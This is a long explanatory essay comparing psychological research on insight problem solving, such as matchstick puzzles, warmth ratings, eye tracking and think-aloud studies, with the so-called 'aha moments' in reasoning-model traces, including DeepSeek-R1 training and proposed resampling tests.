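# Impasse, trial and error, and insight in language-model problem solving

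## The human model of insight and the traces it is applied to

An insight problem is a puzzle that most people first see in a way that rules out the solution, although they already know everything they need to solve it. According to psychologists, the solver typically tries the obvious approaches, gets stuck, suddenly sees the puzzle differently, and then works out and checks the answer. Since 2025 researchers have applied the same description to reasoning models, which are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write extended working before they answer. That working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, often contains failed attempts, a "wait", and a new approach that succeeds. It can look a lot like a person having an idea, but it is harder to say whether a similar process produced it, partly because psychologists still disagree about what produces this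 sequence in people.

### A puzzle in matchsticks

Thirteen matchsticks form a false equation in Roman numerals, III = III + III. The solver must make it true by moving one stick, without discarding it. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) report four experiments on puzzles of this kind in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*.

A solver given III = III + III naturally starts with the numerals. Moving a stick from the right-hand side to the left gives four equals five. Moving the upright stick of the plus sign to the next numeral leaves a minus sign and gives three equals four minus three. Trying moves like these is search, and here it fails. After a while the solver has no new idea to try, and either stares at the puzzle or repeats moves that have already failed. Psychologists call this state an impasse. With luck, the solver then notices that a plus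 sign is just two sticks, and that no rule limits an equation to one equals sign. This change in how the solver represents the problem is called restructuring, and it makes new moves available. Laying the upright stick of the plus sign flat, parallel to the other, gives III = III = III. The solver can quickly check that all three numbers match, one stick has moved and none is missing.

People find this hard. Knoblich and colleagues gave 20 Hamburg students five minutes per puzzle, and the median time on III = III + III was the full five minutes, so about half or more ran out of time. On a second puzzle of the same type, IV = IV + IV, the median was 10 seconds. The drop shows how easy the puzzle is for someone who has seen what a solution can look like. It doesn't show that the students learned from their own insights, because the experimenters had told the answer to anyone who failed the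 first time. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) had 189 people think aloud while working on similar puzzles with a four-minute limit. Participants solved 19.2% of the puzzles that needed a second equals sign, compared with 80.7% of the easiest type, which only requires moving a stick from one numeral to another.

All of these people could do the arithmetic. Ohlsson had earlier split the riddle into two questions. If someone eventually solves a puzzle, they were competent to solve it all along, so why did they reach an impasse? And what ended it?

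### Why people get stuck, and how they get out

Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré first described the sequence, in connection with scientific discovery. In 1926 Graham Wallas named four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. In the matchstick problem, preparation is the failed work on the numerals, incubation is the period in which the solver makes no conscious progress, illumination is the thought of a second equals sign, and verification is the check. Wallas's model orders the stages without explaining their cause. The version applied to reasoning traces has slightly different stages: impasse, exploration, sudden resolution and verification. It places exploration only after the impasse, whereas the laboratory versions also include a search before it. The evidence for the order comes largely from solvers' own accounts, and when Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger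 (2015) tracked people's moves in *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, most did not follow that order.

The Gestalt psychologists, including Wolfgang Köhler and Karl Duncker, offered a cause, based on modelling thinking on perception. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* (2023) compares their idea of restructuring to suddenly recognising an ambiguous figure, when the same parts are seen as a different whole. Duncker asked people to mount a candle on a vertical screen, using objects that included a box of nails and a book of matches. People miss the solution, which is to use the box as a shelf, because they see the box as a container. This is fixation, which means keeping to a first idea or a habitual use after it has stopped helping. On the Gestalt account, an impasse lasts until the wrong organisation gives way, and the solution should then arrive all at once. Knoblich and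 colleagues accept that this is roughly what happens with matchstick problems, but they find the account too vague to explain why the reorganisation takes minutes for III = III + III and well under a minute for VI = VII + I, where moving one stick between the numerals gives VII = VI + I.

Ohlsson proposed the theory of representational change to fill that gap. Past experience shapes the solver's first picture of the problem, and that picture determines which moves the solver will consider. If none of those moves works, the solver reaches an impasse that lasts until the picture changes. Knoblich and colleagues tested two ways it might change.

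One is constraint relaxation, in which the solver drops an assumption that the task never imposed. Several such assumptions come from school arithmetic, including that numbers and operations such as plus do not change arbitrarily, and that an equation states a calculation, so a statement like X = X is pointless. The theory ranks these assumptions by scope, meaning how much of the solver's representation of the problem must change if the assumption is dropped. It predicts that solvers will drop assumptions about single numerals first and assumptions about the whole equation last. III = III + III should therefore be very hard, because the solver must give up both the assumption about operations and the one about whole equations.

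The other is chunk decomposition, in which the solver breaks a familiar pattern into its parts. VII is easy to break up because V and I already have meanings. X is a tighter chunk because a single slanted stick means nothing in Roman numerals. To solve XI = III + III, the solver slides one stick of the X to make a V, which gives VI = III + III. This changes only a number, as in the easiest puzzles, but the median solution time in Hamburg was 140 seconds, compared with 40 for those puzzles.

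A later experiment in the same paper reversed the hard puzzle, III = III + III. People had to repair VI = III = III by turning the second equals sign into a plus. The stick and the rotation are the same, but the odd-looking equation is now the starting point and the ordinary one is the goal. The median time fell to 27 seconds, and people who had seen this version later found the usual version easier. Writing the X puzzle with two equals signs did not help in the same way when people first saw it. So most of the trouble with III = III + III seems to come from people's idea of what an equation may look like, and very little from the physical move.

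Under this theory, solvers should reach an impasse whenever their first representation of the problem excludes the answer. The impasse should last longer the wider the assumption or the tighter the chunk. The solution comes suddenly because it takes only one move, which is quick to carry out once the representation changes. Knoblich and colleagues describe relaxation as "one of the mind's responses to persistent failure" rather than as a deliberate step. They also reject the idea that people get stuck only because each failed attempt makes the same attempt more likely. If that were so, solvers would need a break or outside help to recover, but many of these participants recovered without either.

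In 2001, James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed a different cause, known as progress monitoring. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* (Jones, 2003) compares their theory with Ohlsson's. The best-known case for their theory is the nine-dot problem, in which the solver must join a three-by-three square of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. MacGregor and colleagues attributed its difficulty to how people judge their progress, whereas the usual explanation is that people assume the lines must stay inside the square. In their account, people choose each line to cross out as many dots as possible, then compare the result with what they need, which is just over two dots per line. The first line takes three dots and the next two take two each, so the solver seems to be making enough progress and has no reason to look for another kind of move until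 the fourth line, when two dots remain and no line inside the square takes both.

They tested this by drawing one line of the solution in advance. On the usual explanation, a horizontal line extending past the square should help most, because it shows the solver that lines may leave the square. Solvers were helped more by a diagonal line across the square, which gives no such hint but makes the shortage of dots apparent sooner.

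According to the progress-monitoring theory, solvers therefore turn to new ideas when they notice they are falling short, which happens earlier for people who can look several moves ahead. The theory doesn't require a long period of being stuck, and Jones points out that many nine-dot solvers may never have one, because they keep making moves that look like progress until it is too late. *Modelling insight* implemented the theory for the nine-dot problem in ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thought, and the program accounts for impasse, fixation and the "aha". The theory is hard to apply to the matchstick problems, since a puzzle solved in one move offers no partial progress to monitor.

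The two theories were developed on different puzzles, which makes it hard to choose between them. Jones tested both on a third kind, a sliding-car game with unlimited moves. Players have to move a taxi before its exit is clear, but most do not think of moving it until the end. The results gave some support to each theory, and representational change better predicted how people did when Jones altered the puzzle. *Insight and search in Katona's five-square problem* (Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, 2014) combines the theories by proposing that people search and that their representation determines how wide the search is. That looks like the sensible position, although it gives up the clear predictions that made the separate theories testable.

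Robert Weisberg has long argued that insight needs no special process. In 1981, Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people that the lines in the nine-dot problem had to leave the square, and the hint did not necessarily improve performance. If the assumption that the lines must stay inside were the only difficulty, the hint should have been enough. In Weisberg's view, people apply what they know and extend it step by step when it falls short, so an impasse is the point where familiar methods run out, and an answer that seems to come from nowhere is reached by ordinary steps. Weisberg (2020) presents leaps of insight as a challenge to the claim that creative thinking is analytic thinking. Knoblich and colleagues reply that gradual extension may describe a painter revising a canvas for months, but does not explain why one single-move puzzle takes far longer than another.

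Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon took a middle position in 1990. As Nasvytis and Fan summarise it, insight is a shift from searching within one representation of the problem to searching within another. On this account, solvers do restructure the problem, but they still solve it by searching. At an impasse, the solver is searching within the wrong representation. Reaching the right one can take a long time, but the answer can then come quickly.

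Knoblich and colleagues grant that people surely do generate moves until one works, but they object that this does not predict which moves come late. Weisberg's definition of insight, which Jones uses, requires restructuring as well as several failures followed by success, so simple trial and error should not be enough. The matchstick puzzle shows how hard the restructuring condition is to enforce. A patient solver who tried each of the thirteen sticks in every legal position would eventually get to the plus sign after several failures, without ever seeing the equation differently. Someone watching only the moves could easily take this for insight.

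### How a reasoning model comes to write a trace

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating this step thousands of times produces a trace. Normally the model cannot delete anything, so its wrong turns stay in the trace and any corrections come after them. A person who works silently and then writes up the answer leaves no record of either.

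Fedor and colleagues distinguish a solver's mental processes, behaviour and feelings, and they identify an impasse in behaviour by inactivity or repeated moves. Inactivity has no counterpart while a model is producing a trace, because the computation advances only by adding tokens. The model can repeat itself, and it can also write "I'm stuck", which resembles a person's report of an impasse, but the words and the repetition may not occur in the same place.

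Reinforcement learning makes traces longer, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an example with an unusually simple setup. The researchers trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from a base model, a network with no special training in reasoning, and giving it problems whose answers a program could check. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no advice about reflecting, checking or trying alternatives. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers.

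For each problem the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets a score relative to its group:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes sixteen responses and four are correct. If we ignore the markers, a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the network to make the responses with positive scores more probable and the others less probable, with limits on how far the network can move in one update. If all sixteen responses are correct, or all sixteen are wrong, the group gives no signal about which responses to prefer.

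The score applies to the whole response, so if a trace goes down a dead end, contains a "wait", starts again and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the dead end and the "wait" along with the rest. Length is not rewarded in itself, but if responses that go on to check and retry are right more often, training will favour them and traces will get longer. DeepSeek's researchers interpret their results this way. Average response length rose through the run, with working that ranged from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Both increases fit the explanation, but this does not establish how much of the accuracy gain came from the extra length.

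### The passage DeepSeek called an "aha moment"

The comparison with human insight took off from one excerpt in that report. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was working on this problem: if *a* > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. The trace squares both sides, rearranges, squares again, and arrives at a fourth-degree equation:

*x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + (*a*² − *a*) = 0

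The line that made the excerpt famous comes some way later: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It is followed by a proposal to re-evaluate step by step.

It happens that this problem does contain a step much like the second equals sign. Solving the equation for *x* is unpleasant. But *a*, which everyone reads as a fixed number, appears only to the second power, and if the solver treats *a* as the unknown the expression factors:

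(*a* − *x*² − *x* − 1)(*a* − *x*² + *x*) = 0

From there, finding the single valid solution, *x* = (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2, is routine. Swapping the roles of *a* and *x* is restructuring in the full sense because it changes what kind of equation is being solved.

After the "aha" in the printed excerpt, the model goes back to the original equation, squares both sides exactly as before, and suggests squaring again. The excerpt ends there. It contains a reconsideration phrase (wording such as "wait" or "let's reevaluate") but no change of approach, where the model drops one strategy for another, and no answer. The model may have found the factorisation a few lines later or repeated the same algebra to the end.

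In discussing the passage, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model was learning to spend more time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach, that such behaviour arose spontaneously, and that the moment was an "aha" for them as well. In the report as first posted in January 2025, they measured accuracy and response length. They did not count how many traces contained passages like this one, or how often a new strategy followed. They also did not compare the accuracy of traces with and without such passages, or check whether the base model already wrote this way before reinforcement learning.

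A later, expanded version of the report added a count of "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "but", "however" and "check", from a list drawn up by three experts. The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. Longer responses would account for some of that rise, but they are a poor explanation for the pattern of "wait", which was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. This is decent evidence that training changed the model's style of working at a particular stage. It is much weaker evidence of insight, because "but" and "check" often appear in working that never changes course.

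The phrase "aha moment" also had two meanings. In the excerpt, it refers to a line in one attempt at one problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) takes it to mean the emergence during training of the model's ability to reconsider what it has written. Only the first meaning resembles a person working on a matchstick problem, and this is the one the press used. The technology site BGR, in *Developers caught DeepSeek R1 having an aha moment on its own*, called the text "as close to hearing someone think aloud" as one could get.

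Other groups repeated the training on smaller models within days and reported aha moments of their own, typically along with longer responses. By 7 February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had examined the same kind of training in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* and doubted that any such moment occurred.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) made the link to psychology explicit, citing Köhler, Duncker, and Kaplan and Simon, and proposed a much stricter test than finding the word "wait" in a trace. The test compares checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive moments of its training. A checkpoint has an "aha" on a problem if all earlier checkpoints consistently failed on it and rarely changed approach partway through, and if the checkpoint's traces that do change approach are right more often than its traces overall. The failures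 in this test belong to earlier versions of the network, whereas the student in Hamburg failed and then succeeded within the same five minutes, with the failed moves still in mind. The trace that finally succeeds need not contain an impasse.

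## Laboratory studies of people: how well the stages hold

People who solve insight problems don't always reach an impasse either. Psychologists have tested the human model by asking people how close they feel to a solution, recording where they look, tracking their moves and having them think aloud, and some parts have held up much better than others.

### Feeling close to the answer

Weisberg and Alba claimed in 1981 that there was no evidence that insight is a distinct process. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, accepted that this had been true at the time and ran what became the classic test of whether insight is sudden. People who solve a problem step by step should feel closer to the answer as they go, but if the answer depends on a sudden restructuring, they should feel no closer until they have it.

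Every 15 seconds, when the experimenter clicked, participants marked how close they felt to a solution on a three-centimetre line running from cold to hot. Psychologists call these marks warmth ratings. In the first experiment, 26 volunteers worked on five insight problems and five ordinary ones, and 19 of them gave usable data. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake in 60 days, and the solver must say when they covered half of it (day 59). In one ordinary problem, the solver must measure out exactly 77 ounces of water using containers of other sizes. In the second experiment, the ordinary problems were school algebra, and 39 of 73 students gave usable ratings.

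In both experiments, warmth rose more steadily on the ordinary problems. During the last minute before a correct answer, ratings for algebra climbed gradually while those for insight problems hardly moved. To measure the difference, Metcalfe and Wiebe took the problems each person had solved and calculated a correlation called gamma, which amounts to pairing every ordinary problem with every insight problem:

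gamma = (pairs where warmth rose more on the ordinary problem − pairs where it rose more on the insight problem) ÷ all pairs without a tie

Gamma is 1 if warmth always rises more on the ordinary problem and 0 if the pairs split evenly. The average was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, or slightly lower when the researchers ignored how long each attempt took. A gamma of 0.35 means that warmth rose more on the ordinary problem in about two-thirds of the pairs. This is a real tendency, but it is far from a clean split between the two kinds of problem.

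Before starting the second experiment, students also ranked its problems by how likely they thought they were to solve each one. The rankings predicted success fairly well for algebra (a gamma of 0.40) and hardly at all for insight problems (0.08). The share of the whole group that solved an insight problem predicted an individual's success very well (0.77), so the students' poor predictions weren't due to the problems being equally hard. On average, students expected to solve 59% of the insight problems and solved 34%.

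Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that their criterion for an insight problem "was not well defined", and they felt free to leave out problems that earlier participants had described as a grind. This makes a difference between the two sets of problems easier to find. They then proposed defining insight by a flat run of warmth ratings followed by a jump, which would make insight sudden by definition.

Later results are mixed. In 2018 Kizilirmak and colleagues found that warmth rose more abruptly on word puzzles when people reported an "aha" than when they did not. But *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) found no difference in warmth between insight and non-insight solutions when 51 people worked out how magic tricks were done. Warmth ratings also record only a feeling, and Ohlsson has suggested that the suddenness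 is an illusion that arises because people cannot observe their own thought processes.

### Looking at the right part of the puzzle

Eye tracking avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on what people can report. In 2001 Knoblich, Ohlsson and Gary Raney recorded where people looked while they worked on III = III + III. Everyone began by looking at the numerals. People who went on to solve the puzzle shifted their gaze towards the plus and equals signs in the final third of their working time, while those who failed kept looking at the numerals. This is good evidence that solvers restructure the problem, because there is little reason to study the plus sign until changing it seems possible. But solvers took around five minutes, so the final third could last well over a minute, and the shift could have been sudden or gradual.

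Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, divided the working time into ten equal periods instead of three. They used VI = VI + VI, which needs the same trick, and an easier puzzle that only requires changing a numeral. After each puzzle, they asked solvers about the "aha" experience. On the hard puzzle, solvers often paid more and more attention to the plus sign well before they had the answer. The earlier this increase began, the less sudden and surprising the solution felt. People's reports of suddenness therefore seem to reflect something about how they reached the answer, but the restructuring itself can be gradual.

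The earlier studies that Bilalić and colleagues review give mixed evidence on whether solutions come suddenly or gradually. Cushen and Wiley had people repeatedly rate the importance of each circle in a puzzle where moving three circles turns a triangle upside down. The ratings changed suddenly in 68% of cases and gradually in the rest. In a similar study of magic tricks by Danek and colleagues, 14% of correct solutions showed a sudden pattern, 10% showed a gradual one, and most showed neither. In an anagram study by Ellis and colleagues, people looked less and less at an irrelevant letter for several seconds before solving, even when the answer seemed to come suddenly. But that result is an average over many people, and if each person switched attention instantly but at a different moment, the average would still change gradually.

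The choice of statistics can also hide a jump. Suppose a solver looks at the plus sign 10% of the time in each of the first nine periods and 60% of the time in the tenth. A straight line fitted to those ten numbers rises steadily from about 3% to 27%. In *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to the method the same team had used in 2019. They used nonlinear models instead, including change-point analysis, which estimates when a trend changes. This placed the solvers' shift towards the plus sign around the ninth of the ten periods.

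Graf and colleagues call their paper a reanalysis of the published study, but they also say it presents "another set of data where the jump is sudden", so the new analysis did not simply reverse the old result. Only 34% of the 61 participants (about 21 people) solved the puzzle within five minutes. Each period could last up to 30 seconds, so even a clear break between two periods could reflect either a sudden insight or half a minute of thought.

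After five minutes, the researchers told everyone still working that they could change the operators too. Another 11% then solved the puzzle, and their attention gradually moved to the plus sign. The same puzzle can apparently produce both patterns, depending on what the solver knows, although the gradual pattern was seen in about seven people at most.

### Getting stuck, and saying so

Fedor and colleagues tested the order of the stages with the five-square problem. Matchsticks form a cross of five squares, and the solver must move three sticks to leave four squares of equal size. Most people keep the sticks close to the cross, as if the shape had to stay in one piece. The 129 participants, nearly all recruited online, had 15 minutes. The researchers excluded 28 of them from the main analysis for making only one attempt. Most of these 28 had solved the problem within about half a minute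 and may have already known the answer.

The researchers counted how many different positions each of the remaining 101 people had used so far, a count that rises while someone is searching. To find a behavioural impasse, they looked for three or more moves in a row that used no new position, or a pause more than two standard deviations above that person's average gap between moves.

By this measure, 19 of the 39 solvers fit the standard stage models, as did 8 of the 62 people who failed. But the models allow for people who solve the problem without getting stuck, and 8 of those 19 solvers did so. Only 11 solvers, or 28% of the 39, searched, went through a single impasse and then found the answer. The 20 solvers who didn't fit the models went back and forth between searching and being stuck.

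Some of this back and forth probably comes from the definition. Anyone who makes enough moves will have a few unusually long pauses, and some participants may have left the computer, so 28% could be too low. But 16 solvers never made three moves in a row without trying a new position, so not everyone goes through a spell of repetition. Fedor and colleagues proposed a looser model in which search, repetition and inactivity can follow one another in any order, both before and after restructuring. Fleck and Weisberg had reached a similar view in 2013 from recordings of people thinking aloud. Some of their participants solved insight problems by drawing on similar problems or using rules of thumb, and only some restructured the problem after repeated failure.

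In the five-square experiment, 67 of the 101 participants also had an "I'm stuck" button, and 42 of them used it. They pressed it about as often per minute while trying new positions as while repeating old ones or pausing. People who failed pressed it no more in the second half of their 15 minutes than in the first. Among those who failed, 79% pressed it at least once, compared with 33% of those who succeeded, although those who failed also had more time to press it. Reports of an impasse may therefore help identify who is struggling, but they are of little use for identifying when. People may not notice they are stuck, they may forget the button while concentrating, or repetition and pauses may be poor signs of an impasse.

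Reports of an "aha" were much more closely associated with success, with 74% of solvers and 10% of the others reporting one. They were not associated with having been stuck, and three solvers reported an "aha" after a short search with no sign of an impasse.

### Thinking aloud

A recording of someone thinking aloud gives far more information than a button press, and it is the nearest human counterpart to a reasoning trace. Researchers who treat it as a record of thinking have to assume that talking does not change the thinking. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended this assumption in a large review, concluding that voicing thoughts as they come may slow people down but does not otherwise change their thinking, whereas having to explain those thoughts does.

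Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, challenged this for insight problems. In their first experiment, they interrupted 86 students two minutes into each problem. One group wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, and the other did a crossword. The writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group 45.8%. The second experiment, with 123 students, added a group that worked without interruption, in case the crossword had helped by giving people a rest. That group solved 51.2%, the crossword group 47.5% and the writers 37.3%, which suggests that the writing made people less likely to solve the problems.

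In the third and fourth experiments, people who thought aloud solved fewer insight problems than people who worked in silence, but about as many ordinary problems of similar difficulty. In the fourth experiment, the gap was 35 percentage points on insight problems and less than two on ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues wondered whether people who talk stick to their first approach because changing course in front of an experimenter is embarrassing, so they told some participants that they might be in a rut and should consider another approach. Talking still lowered these participants' success rate by 22 points on insight problems, and now also by 29 points on ordinary ones. The researchers had not clearly predicted this. They suggested that the hint made people search their memories for a missing trick, which is hard to do while talking.

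A larger study did not find the same effect. In *Verbalization and problem solving*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) gave 80 students 32 problems. Half of the students thought aloud and half worked silently. Thinking aloud was no more harmful on insight problems than on others, but its effect did depend on whether the problem was spatial. Students who thought aloud did worse on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones, though few of the differences were individually significant. At least two of the three insight problems in Schooler's main experiments have a large spatial element, and the ordinary ones were mostly verbal, so the harm he found on insight problems may have come from the difficulty of putting shapes into words. Gilhooly and colleagues also cite two earlier null results, one from Fleck and Weisberg on Duncker's candle problem and one from Weisberg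 on three problems with 55 people in each group.

Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, found that talking while working made students much less likely to solve an insight problem but much more likely to solve an ordinary one. They divided 120 Milan students into four groups of 30. The insight problem was a deer drawn with five lines, and students had to change one line to make it look in another direction. Of those who worked in silence, 57% solved it, compared with 13% of those who talked. The ordinary problem was a sum with letters in place of numbers, and talking raised the success rate from 30% to 80%.

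These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment had only one problem of each kind. Only the deer problem is spatial, so Gilhooly's objection applies here too. The students also had to explain the procedure they were using, which is the kind of talking that Ericsson and Simon expected to interfere. Macchi and colleagues blame constant, enforced talking, which they think takes up mental resources that unconscious analysis needs.

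The time limit may also matter. *When Distraction Helps* (Ball, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) reports some sign that thinking aloud hurt performance up to and beyond the midpoint of the time allowed, but no sign of harm in the final solution rates. Time limits don't reconcile the other studies, though. Thinking aloud did no special harm to insight among Gilhooly's students, who had only four minutes per problem, but did huge harm among Macchi's, who had ten. Thinking aloud probably does hurt on some problems, particularly those where the solver has to see a figure differently, but the evidence that it hurts insight as such is weaker.

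The think-aloud experiment by Nasvytis and Fan used matchstick puzzles, which are also figures. It required all participants to talk, so nobody knows how they would have done in silence. Each person worked on five puzzles. In the Same group, all five needed the same kind of move, and in the Different group, each needed a different kind. The experimenters never revealed the answer to a puzzle that someone had failed.

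The Same group's estimated accuracy rose from 32% on the first puzzle to 75% on the fifth, while the Different group's stayed between 32% and 39%. After a first success, people in the Same group solved 84% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 44% in the Different group. People in the Same group also sometimes said what kind of puzzle they were facing, or that it resembled an earlier one. These remarks rose from 0.3% of their utterances on the first puzzle they solved to 2.1% on the ones they solved later, but stayed close to zero in the Different group. People can evidently put an insight into words when they have a chance to reuse it, although they seldom do.

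Nasvytis and Fan add that the precursors of insight may remain hard to articulate, but their data bear on this only indirectly. They treat the first correct answer as the sign of restructuring, even on puzzles solved just by moving a stick from one numeral to another. A classifier distinguished what people said on their first solved puzzle from what they said on earlier failures with 64% accuracy in the Same group and 75% in the Different group, but it may have partly picked up people stating the solution. Participants also mentioned about two fewer candidate moves when they first succeeded, but the failed attempts all ran the full four minutes, leaving more time to mention moves.

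In 1937, Helen Durkin noticed that people thinking aloud usually went quiet for a moment just before a sudden reorganisation. Nasvytis and Fan's participants talked for a larger share of the time on puzzles they solved, but a measure taken over a whole attempt could easily miss a brief pause. If Durkin was right, think-aloud recordings contain the least speech just before the reorganisation, when it would be most useful.

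### What to test a machine against

Researchers who define insight differently can reach different conclusions about the human model. Lee (2015), in *Support for Gestalt Versus Business-as-Usual Theories of Insight Depends on Operational Definition*, had 102 students think aloud while working on six classic problems, and the definition affected which theory the evidence supported. A test for machines should therefore rely on what researchers can observe without first agreeing on how to define insight.

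In the five-square problem, about half of the positions used by people who failed were repeats, compared with about 30% for solvers. As people went on, they used the eight positions closest to the cross about a quarter less, and the twelve positions that can form part of a solution twice as much. Together with the eye movements, this is fairly strong evidence that people start with too narrow a view of the problem and that successful solvers widen it. Researchers can look for the same change in the range of moves a model writes down.

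Researchers can also give the model another puzzle of the same kind. The Same group's improvement suggests that a solver who has found the right way to see a puzzle can use it again. A second success is stronger evidence of restructuring than a single one, though it isn't proof, since someone who hits on the answer by luck can remember it too.

A fixed order of stages is a much poorer standard for judging whether a model's trace resembles human problem solving. A trace can alternate between new ideas and old mistakes, or reach the answer gradually, and still resemble a person's. If a model writes that it is stuck, researchers need to check the surrounding moves, because people's reports of being stuck did not match their moves. For comparison, researchers need a group of people who think aloud and, as Schooler and colleagues advised, a group who work silently, in case talking lowers the human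 score.

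## Theory: different processes that would leave the same stages in a trace

A trace can match every stage of the four-stage model without showing which process produced it. A language model that tries several approaches, writes that it is stuck and then finds the answer may have changed how it represents the problem, but at least three other processes would produce much the same text.

### Four candidates

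In restructuring, the model starts to represent the problem differently, as a person does when they realise that a plus sign is just two sticks. Its chance of solving the problem is close to zero before the change and much higher afterwards.

Repeated attempts can solve the problem without any such change. The model keeps drawing approaches from the same range until one works. Each attempt has the same small chance of working, regardless of earlier failures.

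The model may also settle on the answer early. The matchstick problem III = III + III has been in the psychology literature since the 1990s, so a model may have learned the solution in training and have it available from the first line. The trace would then describe a search for an answer the model already had.

The remaining candidate is imitation. Models learn from text that includes people's accounts of getting stuck and unstuck, and they can reproduce the phrasing. In that case, ordinary calculation elsewhere in the trace may still find the answer, but phrases like "I'm stuck" and "wait" do not help find it.

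A model can also learn to search by imitation. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove that a model trained only to predict the next step in transcripts of an efficient search can search almost as well, if its predictions are close enough. The number of transcripts it needs grows fairly slowly with the length of the problem. Imitation is therefore a separate explanation only when the copied phrases make no difference to the outcome.

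### Thirteen failures and a success

Suppose a hypothetical solver makes independent attempts, each with a 0.05 chance of success. The chance of 13 failures in a row is 0.95^13, or about 0.51, and the chance of 14 is about 0.49, so the median solver needs 14 attempts. Its trace contains 13 failures and then a solution, which looks like a long impasse followed by insight, although the last attempt was no more likely to work than the first.

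A second solver has no chance of solving the problem until it changes its representation, and a 0.5 chance on every attempt afterwards. If the change has a 1 in 19 chance of happening before each attempt, this solver needs 20 attempts on average, with a median of 14, the same as the first solver. Counting attempts would therefore barely distinguish the two, even over thousands of problems.

The two solvers differ in their chance of success from a given point onwards. If researchers could return the second solver to the moment just after the change 20 times, and let it make one attempt each time, it would succeed about 10 times. The first solver would succeed about once in 20 attempts, whichever moment they returned it to. Researchers can't do this with a person, but they can restart a language model from any point in its trace.

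The zero in this example fits Ohlsson's theory better than it fits a language model, which gives every possible token some probability. Wolf and colleagues' proofs require the model to have at least a small chance of taking a correct next step. Restructuring in a model would therefore be a large rise in the chance of success, not a change from impossible to possible.

Attempts within one trace are also unlikely to be independent, because the model's earlier failures are part of the text it is continuing. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, measured this effect on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They gave two models up to 64 attempts at each of 11 hard theorems. DeepSeek-Prover's success rate was 75.3% when every attempt started afresh and 24.5% when its failed proofs and the error messages stayed in its context. Qwen3.6-27B's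 rates were 62.8% and 44.5%, but with so few theorems that difference could be due to chance.

A larger experiment with single retries suggests why. DeepSeek-Prover solved 35 of 137 theorems when the prompt only stated that an earlier proof had failed, 14 when it also contained that proof, and 33 when it contained a failed proof of a different theorem. When the prompt contained the model's own failed proof, the model copied it in 60.8% of retries. This looks a lot like fixation, and it could make an impasse much longer than the formula for independent attempts predicts. But Li and Li had turned off Qwen's extended reasoning, so the effect may be weaker in models that reason at length about their mistakes.

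Failures can also help. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, with two options at each, and the model chooses at random. On average, one attempt in 1,024 will succeed. If the model identifies its earliest mistake after each failure and avoids it from then on, it will succeed after at most ten failures. Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that noticing only late mistakes helps little. In the ten-step case, after 31 failures, a model that noticed mistakes only in the second half would be no more likely to get the first step right than it was at the start.

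This kind of search involves no restructuring, but its attempts are not independent. In the ten-step example, each mistake it rules out doubles the chance of success, so that chance should rise in many small steps instead of one jump. Wolf and colleagues saw a pattern closer to this in a small reasoning model, whose chance of success usually rose in several stages.

### What would tell the candidates apart

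The most direct test is resampling, which means letting a model continue many times from the same point. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang et al., 2026) defines the "potential" of a partial trace as the share of its continuations that are correct. If the model restructured the problem, the potential should jump at the turning point. A lucky idea would also cause a jump, so researchers should look at continuations in which the next try fails. In the example, a model that has restructured the problem should still have a 0.5 chance of success on the try after that, whereas one that was merely lucky should be back at 0.05. If the model had settled on the answer early, the potential should be high all along, even where the trace describes an impasse.

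The length limit can distort this test. With room for 20 attempts, the solver with a constant 0.05 chance per attempt has a 64% chance of success at the start and a 30% chance after 13 failures, only because it has fewer attempts left. Every continuation should therefore get the same length allowance, wherever it starts.

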